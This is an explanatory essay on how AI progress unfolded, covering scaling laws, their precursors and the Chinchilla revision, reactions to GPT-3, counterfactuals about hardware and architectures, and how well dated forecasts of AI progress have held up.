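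| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the formula | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, and the formula from Kaplan's group predicts a loss of 1.76 for that much compute. In his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen estimated GPT-3's loss at 1.73 from the curve OpenAI published with the model. The two figures come from different collections of text, so their close agreement is partly luck, but the trend clearly continued well past the models Kaplan's group had measured.

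Language models' prediction errors couldn't keep shrinking forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that two of their formulas contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. They expected their laws to fail at or before that point, though they thought it could be ten times higher or lower. They described the point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute.

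### From loss to abilities

Kaplan's group warned that a smoothly falling loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability, just as steady overall economic growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it. They left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful language tasks.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives an example of how two models can have nearly the same loss (average prediction error) but noticeably different abilities. One model always uses "she" for a woman called Janelle, while the other picks "he" or "she" at random. Any reader would notice the second model's mistakes, but such pronouns make up so little of a text that the two losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. Someone who knew a future model's loss quite accurately still couldn't tell from it whether the model had learned to use the right pronoun.

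Small improvements in per-token accuracy can also have large effects on long tasks. A commenter called janus, replying to a 2021 post by the blogger nost, imagined a task of 100 tokens in which any bad token ruins the result. A model that gets each token right 90 percent of the time almost never completes the task. At 99 percent it succeeds more than a third of the time, and at 99.9 percent about nine times in ten. Real tasks tolerate more errors, but the example shows how steady progress on single tokens can look like a sudden new skill.

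GPT-3 could often do a task, such as unscrambling anagrams, after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt. This was its most discussed ability, and nothing in the scaling-law formula corresponds to it. Even people at OpenAI who knew the curves couldn't predict abilities from them. Amodei's safety team, for example, had feared that GPT-3 might be AGI.

### Learning curves before 2020

Researchers had drawn similar curves for decades. In 1993 Bell Labs was developing networks that read handwritten digits, and training one on all 60,000 examples could take three weeks. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) wanted to find out early which networks were worth training on the full set.

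They modelled a network's error on new examples as *a* + *b*/*l*^α, where *l* is the number of training examples, *a* is the limit the error approaches as *l* grows, and *b* and α depend on the task and the network. The error on the training examples rises toward the same limit. Suppose the error is 6 percent on new examples and 2 percent on the training examples. If the two are equally far from the limit, the limit is 4 percent. If α is 0.5, four times as much data would halve both distances, giving errors of 5 and 3 percent.

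Cortes and colleagues tested this on a modified version of LeCun's digit-recognition network, LeNet. They trained it on at most 12,000 examples and predicted that with all 60,000 its error would be less than half the original's. They then spent three weeks on the full training run, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

The Bell Labs group used its curve only to choose between two digit readers, and extended it only fivefold. In a later patent, *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*, Cortes and Jackel also used learning curves to estimate the lowest error that any machine could reach on flawed data. In 1995, Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, another member of the group, published one of the founding papers on support vector machines, a method that many researchers later preferred to neural networks. The two evidently hadn't concluded that bigger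 networks were the future.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, came much closer. They worked at Baidu, where Amodei had earlier noticed similar patterns in speech recognition. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech on increasing portions of the available data. The training took about 50 years of GPU time. In each area, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Ten times the data cuts the error by 15 percent at the low end of that range and 55 percent at the high end. Better network designs lowered the curve but didn't make it steeper.

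The Baidu group recommended using the curves to find faults in training, decide how much data to collect and plan hardware. In a follow-up paper, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) calculated that reaching accuracy targets chosen with the help of experts would require datasets 33 to 971 times larger and models 6.6 to 456 times larger. They expected models to reach hundreds of billions of weights, as GPT-3 did the following year. But they estimated that training would take "decades to centuries" on the systems of the time, and they urged chip designers to give more support to recurrent networks, although the transformer had been introduced two years earlier. The Baidu researchers were right about size but expected the wrong design, and they didn't suggest that a model trained this way would learn tasks it hadn't been trained for.

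A precedent is better evidence of foresight if its authors drew the conclusion that later mattered and risked something on it. Kaplan's group meets this test much better than the earlier groups. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and OpenAI then built GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than any model in their experiments. Gwern estimated its cost at about $5 million. Tom Brown, one of Kaplan's co-authors, was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper.

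The 1993 paper stands out as a precedent because of what followed. Theorists had derived such curves by the early 1990s, mostly with steeper exponents than those Baidu later measured. If neural networks had stalled, a historian could have cited the floor in the Bell Labs formula as an early warning. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern asks "what graph should I have believed", because he remembers no graph of neural network performance that would have convinced him earlier. A reader in 1993 could have seen the Bell Labs graph, but had no good reason to extend it from 60,000 digits to most of what people write about.

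There is better evidence that someone else would soon have found the 2020 law itself. Another group had fitted a similar formula relating error to both model size and data, and Kaplan's group cited its work from 2019. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, a 2021 thesis, presents that formula in one chapter and reports that it extrapolates well for both images and language. But by the middle of 2020, only OpenAI had both found the law and spent millions of dollars on it.

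### A revision in 2022

The 2020 paper also recommended that, as the compute budget grows, model size should grow as compute to the power of 0.73 and data only as compute to the power of 0.27. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the development of very large models such as GPT-3.

In March 2022 DeepMind researchers published a study that people call the Chinchilla paper, after the model it introduced. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. For a hundred times as much compute, the two recommendations differ a great deal:

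| Source of the advice | Growth in weights | Growth in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Chinchilla paper, 2022 | 10 times | 10 times |

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used about the same compute but had 280 billion weights and trained on only 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, compared with Chinchilla's twenty, so OpenAI could have trained a better model for the same money.

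DeepMind attributed part of the difference to how Kaplan's group had trained its models. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model's weights as a training run nears its end. Kaplan's group set its schedule for one fixed run length and took some measurements partway through, before the adjustments had become small. This made training on less data look less effective than it could have been.

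The Baidu group had also found in 2017 that data should grow faster than the model, the opposite of Kaplan's result. The two groups measured different things, since Baidu looked for the model that best fitted a given dataset, while Kaplan's group started from a fixed amount of compute. But within five years, three careful groups had given three different answers about how to balance model size and data. They agreed that the error would keep falling, which was the most reliable part of the forecast. Someone who relied on the 2020 paper would have correctly expected larger training runs to produce better models, but would have built models that were too big for their data.

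### How people received GPT-3

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, and Gwern complained that it drew remarkably little interest. The result surprised him. He had expected a model of about 100 billion weights, and recent large models from other laboratories had made him think that returns were starting to shrink. He wrote in his essay that he knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did.

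He argued that GPT-3 supported the scaling hypothesis, because a simple design had gained new abilities mainly by being made larger. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have mixed two units. The 3.3 is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, while the 1.73 appears to use natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was only about 25 percent. This helps his argument, because a smaller drop in loss had been enough to bring the new abilities. He expected a thousand times more compute to cut the loss by almost another 30 percent, but said he didn't know what such a model would learn and knew of nobody who did.

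Gwern also accused the critics of hindsight bias. Few of them seemed shocked by GPT-3, he wrote, because people can always find excuses such as "anyway I predicted it all along", which seems to be a caricature rather than a real quotation. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, he claimed that within half a year researchers were "scrambling to pontificate" about how obvious the result had been. The charge is plausible because hindsight bias is usually strong, but to prove it he would need statements by the same people from before and after GPT-3.

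His own essay has the problem too. It describes "how unsurprising and easily predicted all of this was" to anyone who listened to the right people, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998 Moravec had forecast that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. The forecast was impressive about hardware, but it gave no reason to expect that a program trained to predict web pages would be the first to make good use of that hardware. It would also have been hard to know in 1998 that Moravec was one of the right people.

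The best-known negative reaction was nostalgebraist's post "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Nostalgebraist later explained that the disappointment was with the paper, not the model. In most of the paper's comparisons, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further for each task. Nostalgebraist thought that either the tests badly underrated GPT-3 or its extra size had added very little intelligence, and that the paper couldn't show which.

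This criticism was partly right. janus found that additional examples helped GPT-3 translate French mainly by making the task clear, since the model had already learned French. But the post underestimated GPT-3's importance. The few-shot results it described as unimpressive showed that one model could do many jobs on request, which is how most people now use AI.

A year later nost set out a wider forecast in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The post presents the case for reaching AGI through larger language models as four claims:

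- The loss will keep falling as compute and data grow.
- It may keep falling until only the true randomness of text remains.
- A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities.
- The falling loss makes models smarter quickly enough to matter.

nost accepted everything except the last claim. Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and would automate routine language work without being smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. They would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it". As an example of the failures that would remain, nost described a GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter story in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in hospital. GPT-4 would make this kind of mistake less often, nost predicted, but would still make it.

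This forecast was right that models would become useful for routine writing and would still contradict themselves, as GPT-4 did. nost also showed that some apparent jumps in knowledge were gradual. When a small model failed to name the right American president, the correct answer was often among its ten best guesses. But the forecast was wrong about reasoning, since later language models write large programs and prove new theorems. Developers achieved this partly with reinforcement learning and by letting models work through problems at length, so their success doesn't show that making GPT-3 bigger would have been enough. nost had begun to doubt parts of the argument before publishing it in November 2021. A note added to the draft mentions early results in which some abilities rose suddenly at around 100 billion weights.

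Gwern was right that larger models would gain important new abilities, but he misjudged how companies would respond. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, because Google and DeepMind didn't share OpenAI's belief in scaling. That October, five months after GPT-3 was announced, the largest other dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) was still Microsoft's 17-billion-weight Turing-NLG, which predated GPT-3. But by May 2022 several organizations had built their own versions of GPT-3. He then predicted, in a 2022 essay, that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later, and its rivals soon followed. In a note beside the original text, Gwern now calls this his most important wrong prediction. Such notes make the 2022 essay a fairly good record of what he predicted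 at the time. His 2020 essay is harder to use as a record because he has edited it since.

### One compute trend, two forecasts

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. This gave people who already believed in scaling a reason to expect very capable AI soon.

Other people used the same figure to argue that progress would soon slow. If the largest run of 2018 cost $5 million and the price of compute halved every two years, the cost of the largest run would grow about eightfold a year and pass a trillion dollars within six years. No company could pay that, so growth in compute would have to slow sharply by about 2025. They reasoned that an AI winter would follow unless AGI arrived first.

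They were right that the trend couldn't last, and it was already ending. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and GPT-3 followed 31 months later. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have grown more than 500-fold in that time, but *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly between six and ten months.

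The AI winter didn't come, because slower growth in compute was enough. Developers also learned to get more from each operation by dividing compute differently between model size and data and by improving algorithms. The people who argued from cost couldn't have predicted either development from the 2018 chart.

They also underestimated how much companies would be willing to pay. Gwern, by contrast, looked at GPT-3's cost in 2020 and thought there was room for models a hundred times as expensive, because a few million dollars was a lot for a machine learning experiment but very little for a large company or a government. Andrews counts the scaling laws among the public evidence that insiders took seriously and most of the industry dismissed. But in 2020, even someone who took that evidence seriously and read the charts carefully could expect either a boom or a winter.

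## Could AI progress have taken another route or another pace?

Forecasts from 2020 show what people expected, but not how likely the outcome was. Judging that requires imagining histories that match ours up to some date and then diverge through an accident or a decision, and asking how many of them lead to similar AI. The answer depends partly on the date chosen. By November 2012 a boom in image recognition was nearly certain, because AlexNet had already won the ImageNet competition. In 1966, when Widrow's group gave up on training a second layer, such a boom was still very uncertain.

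The answer also depends on whether we are asking if learning machines would become powerful, when they would, or what form they would take. Nobody can rerun history, but some evidence comes from discoveries that several groups made separately and from experiments in which researchers trained old and new designs side by side.

### Discoveries made more than once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once a culture has the necessary parts, such as boats and steam engines, somebody will put them together. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal case. He thought many discoveries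 look unique only because other people dropped their work when someone beat them to it.

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, pointed out in 1963 that luck alone could produce similar numbers. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree.

| People who reach the same apple, or make the same discovery | Apples, on average | Merton's cases |
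|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

Price's model fits well except in the last row, but it leaves 368 apples untouched. So even if multiple discoveries are common, any particular discovery may easily be missed for a while. If a new group of 1,000 people tried the same tree every decade, though, the chance of missing a given apple five times in a row would be less than 1 percent. A discovery can therefore be almost certain in the long run even though its date depends heavily on luck.

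Different groups have independently made many of the same discoveries in AI, including backpropagation and the training of image networks on GPUs. Groups in Amsterdam and London published the variational autoencoder, a method for training networks that generate images, less than a month apart in December 2013 and January 2014. The transformer had no exact equivalent, but at least two companies were working on the same problem, which was that recurrent networks are hard to train in parallel. In May 2017, a month before the transformer appeared, Facebook researchers published a translation system that solved this by replacing the recurrent network with convolutions.

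AI discoveries are hard to prove independent, because researchers share supervisors and employers and read each other's papers the day they come out. Two groups may have taken an idea from the same talk, so that a single discovery is counted twice. Or a group may abandon its work after reading a rival's paper, and its own discovery then goes uncounted. Merton's argument also can't be disproved if both repeated and unrepeated discoveries count as signs of inevitability.

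### Cheaper experiments

Leech and colleagues estimate that the cost of the computations needed for neural networks fell by a factor of trillions between the 1960s and the 2010s. A trillionfold fall over fifty years means the cost halved about every 15 months. The two GPUs that trained AlexNet cost about $1,000 together. At that rate, similar computing power would have cost about $250,000 in 2002 and $65 million in 1992. A government could have paid for the experiment in 1992, a rich laboratory in 2002, and a student in 2012.

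The price of an experiment matters because most people who could have paid for it earlier didn't expect it to work. Someone who wants to spend $250,000 usually has to convince a committee, while someone who wants to spend $1,000 may only have to convince a supervisor. As the price falls, whether the experiment is run depends less on any one person's conviction. The same calculation suggests that a network like AlexNet could have come several years earlier if somebody had collected the photographs and found the money.

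GPT-3 is a harder case, because it cost about $5 million and OpenAI was unusually willing to spend that much. But other companies were already building increasingly large models. Google's BERT had 340 million weights in October 2018, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion in February 2020, a 50-fold increase in 16 months. Another tenfold increase would have matched GPT-3. Larger models kept doing better on useful tasks, so some company would probably have built one that size without OpenAI.

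Other companies seem to have been in no hurry to build a model like GPT-3, and the organizations that had their own versions by 2022 had GPT-3 to copy. Without it, a delay of a few years seems plausible.

### Chips made for games

Hooker (2020) used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning is one of her examples. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors could do few of these multiplications at once and quickly ran into memory limits. GPUs could do many in parallel because companies had spent billions of dollars developing them to draw 3D scenes for games. Hooker argues that unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks by decades and made a good idea look like a failure.

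Training large neural networks was much cheaper on GPUs than on ordinary processors. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion connections, known for learning to recognize cats, on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. A year later a group at Stanford trained a network of that size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs. Even if each GPU machine cost ten times as much as one of Google's, the saving was more than thirtyfold. If the cost of computing halved every 15 months, ordinary processors would have needed about six years to catch up.

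Without video games, Google could still have trained large networks in 2012, but students in Toronto probably couldn't have. Since the students made the breakthrough, it might in that case have come several years later.

Hardware may also have held back other ideas. Capsule networks, a design from Hinton's group, keep track of how the parts of an object are arranged. In 2019 two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reported that these networks ran poorly on the chips of the time. They blamed the chips' software, which was fast only for standard operations. Their finding doesn't show that capsules would have won on better chips, and Hooker concedes that such alternative histories are hard to model.

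*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to the present and warns that chips optimized for transformers may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one word at a time. Text diffusion isn't the best example, since most of these models are transformers.

The word "lottery" describes 2012 better than later years, because neural networks and hardware no longer match by accident. Google has used its own chips for neural networks since 2015, and the transformer's inventors designed it to train in parallel. As *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out, researchers can also influence hardware by writing software for new chips in advance, which creates a market for them. If neural networks had first succeeded on another kind of chip, companies would have had good reason to improve that chip. Leech and colleagues also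 call the hardware explanation incomplete, because the 2012 breakthrough needed many other innovations.

Data and funding also depended on a few people's decisions. GPT-3's largest source of text was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 and largely paid for. Google and Microsoft had their own copies of the web for their search engines, so losing the archive would mainly have hurt smaller laboratories. If most writing on the web had been behind passwords, every laboratory would have had a problem. The Canadian research organization CIFAR began funding a neural network programme under Hinton in 2004, when the subject was unfashionable. OpenAI relied on a few donors, above all Musk, and then on Microsoft.

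### Was the transformer necessary?

Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs in their 2020 paper on scaling laws. The two designs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about equally well. The LSTMs' predictions stopped improving about 100 tokens into the passage, while the transformers' predictions kept improving with more context.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten designs, most of them variants of the transformer, at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights. The best design changed with size, but the original transformer improved most reliably as it grew. Someone who tested the designs only on a small budget could easily have chosen something other than the original transformer.

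Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which ideas mattered most. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped.

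The group then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The group extrapolated this trend to the compute used for typical notable models in 2023 and added estimates for other changes.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
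|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 advice on model size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 times | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms. These figures are rough, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so the group also had less experience to draw on when tuning them. On the other hand, the comparison counts operations rather than hours, so it leaves out the time an LSTM loses by having to process words in order.

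The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold gain equals about four years of growth. By that measure, if the estimate is about right, a world with LSTMs but no transformer would have been about as far along in 2023 as ours was in 2019. Researchers in that world would also have had six years to look for something better than LSTMs.

Researchers might have found a state-space model. Like an LSTM, it keeps a running summary of the text, but it updates the summary more simply, by multiplying the old summary by one number and adding another. Both numbers can depend on the current word. Two such steps in a row equal one step of the same kind, so a computer can combine the steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. For 1,024 words, this takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

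In 2024 researchers at Nvidia compared state-space models with transformers, using models with 8 billion weights trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying from earlier text and learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

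So the transformer was not the only design that could have worked. But the people who developed its modern rivals could draw on years of experience with transformers and knew what they had to match, so their success doesn't show that anyone would have found these designs in 2017. The hybrid's result also suggests that some attention was hard to do without.

### How much of the progress came from compute?

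*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, the models shared algorithms and data, so differences in ability came mainly from compute. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of *e*, about 2.7.

Among the best models from all companies, ability also rose by 0.297 points a year more than compute can explain. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take *e* to the power of 0.297/0.168, or about six, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year. The best models improved by 0.55 points a year in total, so better algorithms and data account for a little over half of their progress.

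The uncertainty is very large because the three families gave different values for the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain from algorithms anywhere from 1 to 50 times, where 1 would mean no progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, based on how quickly later models matched an earlier one with less compute. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few unusually inefficient models produced most of this result. Another forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, includes a guess that algorithms account for 60 or 80 percent of progress.

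Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article. The report compares several OpenAI models by their loss after pre-training (when a model learns to predict text) and by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

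| Model | Loss after pre-training (lower is better) | Ability index after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 was much more capable. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 and still scored lower. The main reason is reinforcement learning after pre-training, which the loss doesn't measure. The table is therefore evidence against a history that attributes progress to ever larger pre-training runs. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the table doesn't show how far new ideas could have advanced AI without more chips.

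Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than outsiders had assumed, but the threshold is still about 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the largest models could have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for generating training data. He was arguing against a proposal to base limits on pre-training loss, so he had a reason to emphasize what that loss does not measure.

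Algorithms and compute are hard to separate because some ideas help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with only 10¹⁶ operations per training run, the algorithms developed between 2012 and 2023 might have brought a 20-fold gain in efficiency instead of a 3,360-fold gain. If chips had improved more slowly, progress in algorithms would therefore have looked slower too. Researchers might have mistaken some of the best ideas for minor adjustments and dropped them.

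The effect is smaller over shorter periods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company triples its compute in a year and measures a threefold gain from better algorithms. The gain would have been 2.5-fold with the previous year's compute.

Some important ideas can't be measured by how much compute they saved. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues that faster hardware and larger datasets would have achieved little if researchers hadn't found a way to treat language, images and games as the same kind of problem. They had to turn each task into one where a network makes a guess and training corrects it. This is easy for text, because the next word is the correct answer, but image generation took more ingenuity. In one successful method, researchers add random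 noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise, so that it can later turn pure noise into a new picture.

### Which conclusions are robust?

The evidence is strongest on whether AI would have made this progress at all. By 2012 several groups had working deep networks, and the cost of experiments was falling so fast that no single person or laboratory was essential. But this assumes that computing kept getting cheaper, which was not guaranteed. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Developing them took decades, and its rivals Nikon and Canon gave up. GPT-3 didn't need chips made this way, but the leading models since about 2023 have. If ASML had failed too, AI might have reached GPT-3's level when it did and then improved much more slowly.

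Timing is much less certain. By the rough estimates above, some advances might have come two to six years later without gaming chips, the transformer or OpenAI. These delays can't be added together, because researchers who lacked one of the three would have had more time and more reason to find a substitute. Progress could also have been faster, for example if someone had built ImageNet in 2002. So even someone who was certain in 2010 that neural networks would succeed should have been unsure of the date by at least several years in each direction.

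The form AI took was probably the least certain of all. Any successful design had to make good use of parallel chips, which ruled out some designs but not all recurrent networks. Language models also needed a huge supply of text that anyone could copy. With equally good chips but no open web, programs that learned by playing against themselves might have become the main route to general AI, as Sutskever and Brockman expected them to in 2017.

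## How accurate were dated forecasts of AI progress?

Several advances in AI might easily have come a few years earlier or later, so even a good forecaster would have missed many dates. Over seventy years, forecasters have missed in both directions, which is less worrying than if they had always missed in the same one. Some leading researchers of the 1960s expected human-level AI decades too soon, while most people who have forecast AI's test scores since 2021 predicted scores that were too low.

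### Early optimism and its exceptions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late. The mathematician I. J. Good pushed his forecast back. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, then 24 years away, give or take ten years.

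Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, and found that later writers had exaggerated some of this optimism. Simon's most quoted prediction, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. This only partly excuses Simon, because comparative advantage concerns which jobs it makes economic sense to give to machines, and he had said that machines would be capable of every job.

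In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways (it called Alan Turing "Ronald"). But Minsky did predict in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation, which was also far too optimistic.

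Most early researchers published no dated forecast, and sceptics may have had less reason to publish one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two, and he was right. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser judged it largely right, and for roughly the right reasons, but added that he could never know how it would have seemed to him without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

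The earliest known survey, from 1972, also shows divided opinion. Of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent in more than 50 years. A majority therefore expected them by 2022, which was too early, although the most common answer was the latest of the three ranges.

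After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. A later search found only three individual forecasts of it published between 1971 and 1992. All three were extrapolated from trends in computing power, and two were by Hans Moravec. The boom of the early 1980s mostly involved expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to a narrow job. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, when senior figures warned colleagues against another round of promises.

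### Forecasts that stay the same distance away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' dates clustered much as non-experts' did, and predictions current at the time looked like earlier ones that had already failed. This suggests that many people were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of calculating a date.

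However, this result came from a narrow collection of forecasts. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from an edited version of the collection, and 46 of them came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by futurists who mostly knew one another from mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts collected from machine learning researchers might have shown a different pattern.

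In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2040. The average was 2081, because respondents could name any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled it up. It's too early to score the median. The experts' dates for a 10 percent chance, in the early 2020s, have passed without such machines, as should usually happen when the chance is 10 percent.

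Even during this period, some forecasts of narrower goals gave dates that were too late. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating the best human players would take about ten years, though he said he disliked making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Coulom knew the existing methods as well as anyone, but DeepMind added deep neural networks to them and used far more hardware.

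### Surveys of machine learning researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016, two months after AlphaGo's victory. All had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences, and 21 percent of those invited took part. They gave dates for some of 32 milestones and for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they estimated a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, by 2061.

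In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, compared the milestones with what had happened by 2023. He also graded a summer 2022 repeat of the survey, in which 740 researchers answered the same questions.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | When it happened, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
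| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 group did well. Six milestones arrived before its median dates and six after, and only Angry Birds fell outside its 90 percent range. But whether the group's forecast for essays was exactly right depends on how one combines the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and got 2026 for essays.

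The 2022 group did much worse, with nine milestones arriving earlier than forecast and none later. Part of this imbalance comes from grading so soon, because by 2023 a milestone forecast for 2027 could have arrived early but couldn't yet be late. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving when they did. Even if all 32 milestones had a chance of just under 10 percent, we would expect only about three such surprises.

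AI had already reached some of the nine milestones before the 2022 survey. The poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but the median researcher expected this to happen in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the survey only asked about things AI couldn't yet do. That can't explain their forecasts for five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. Researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

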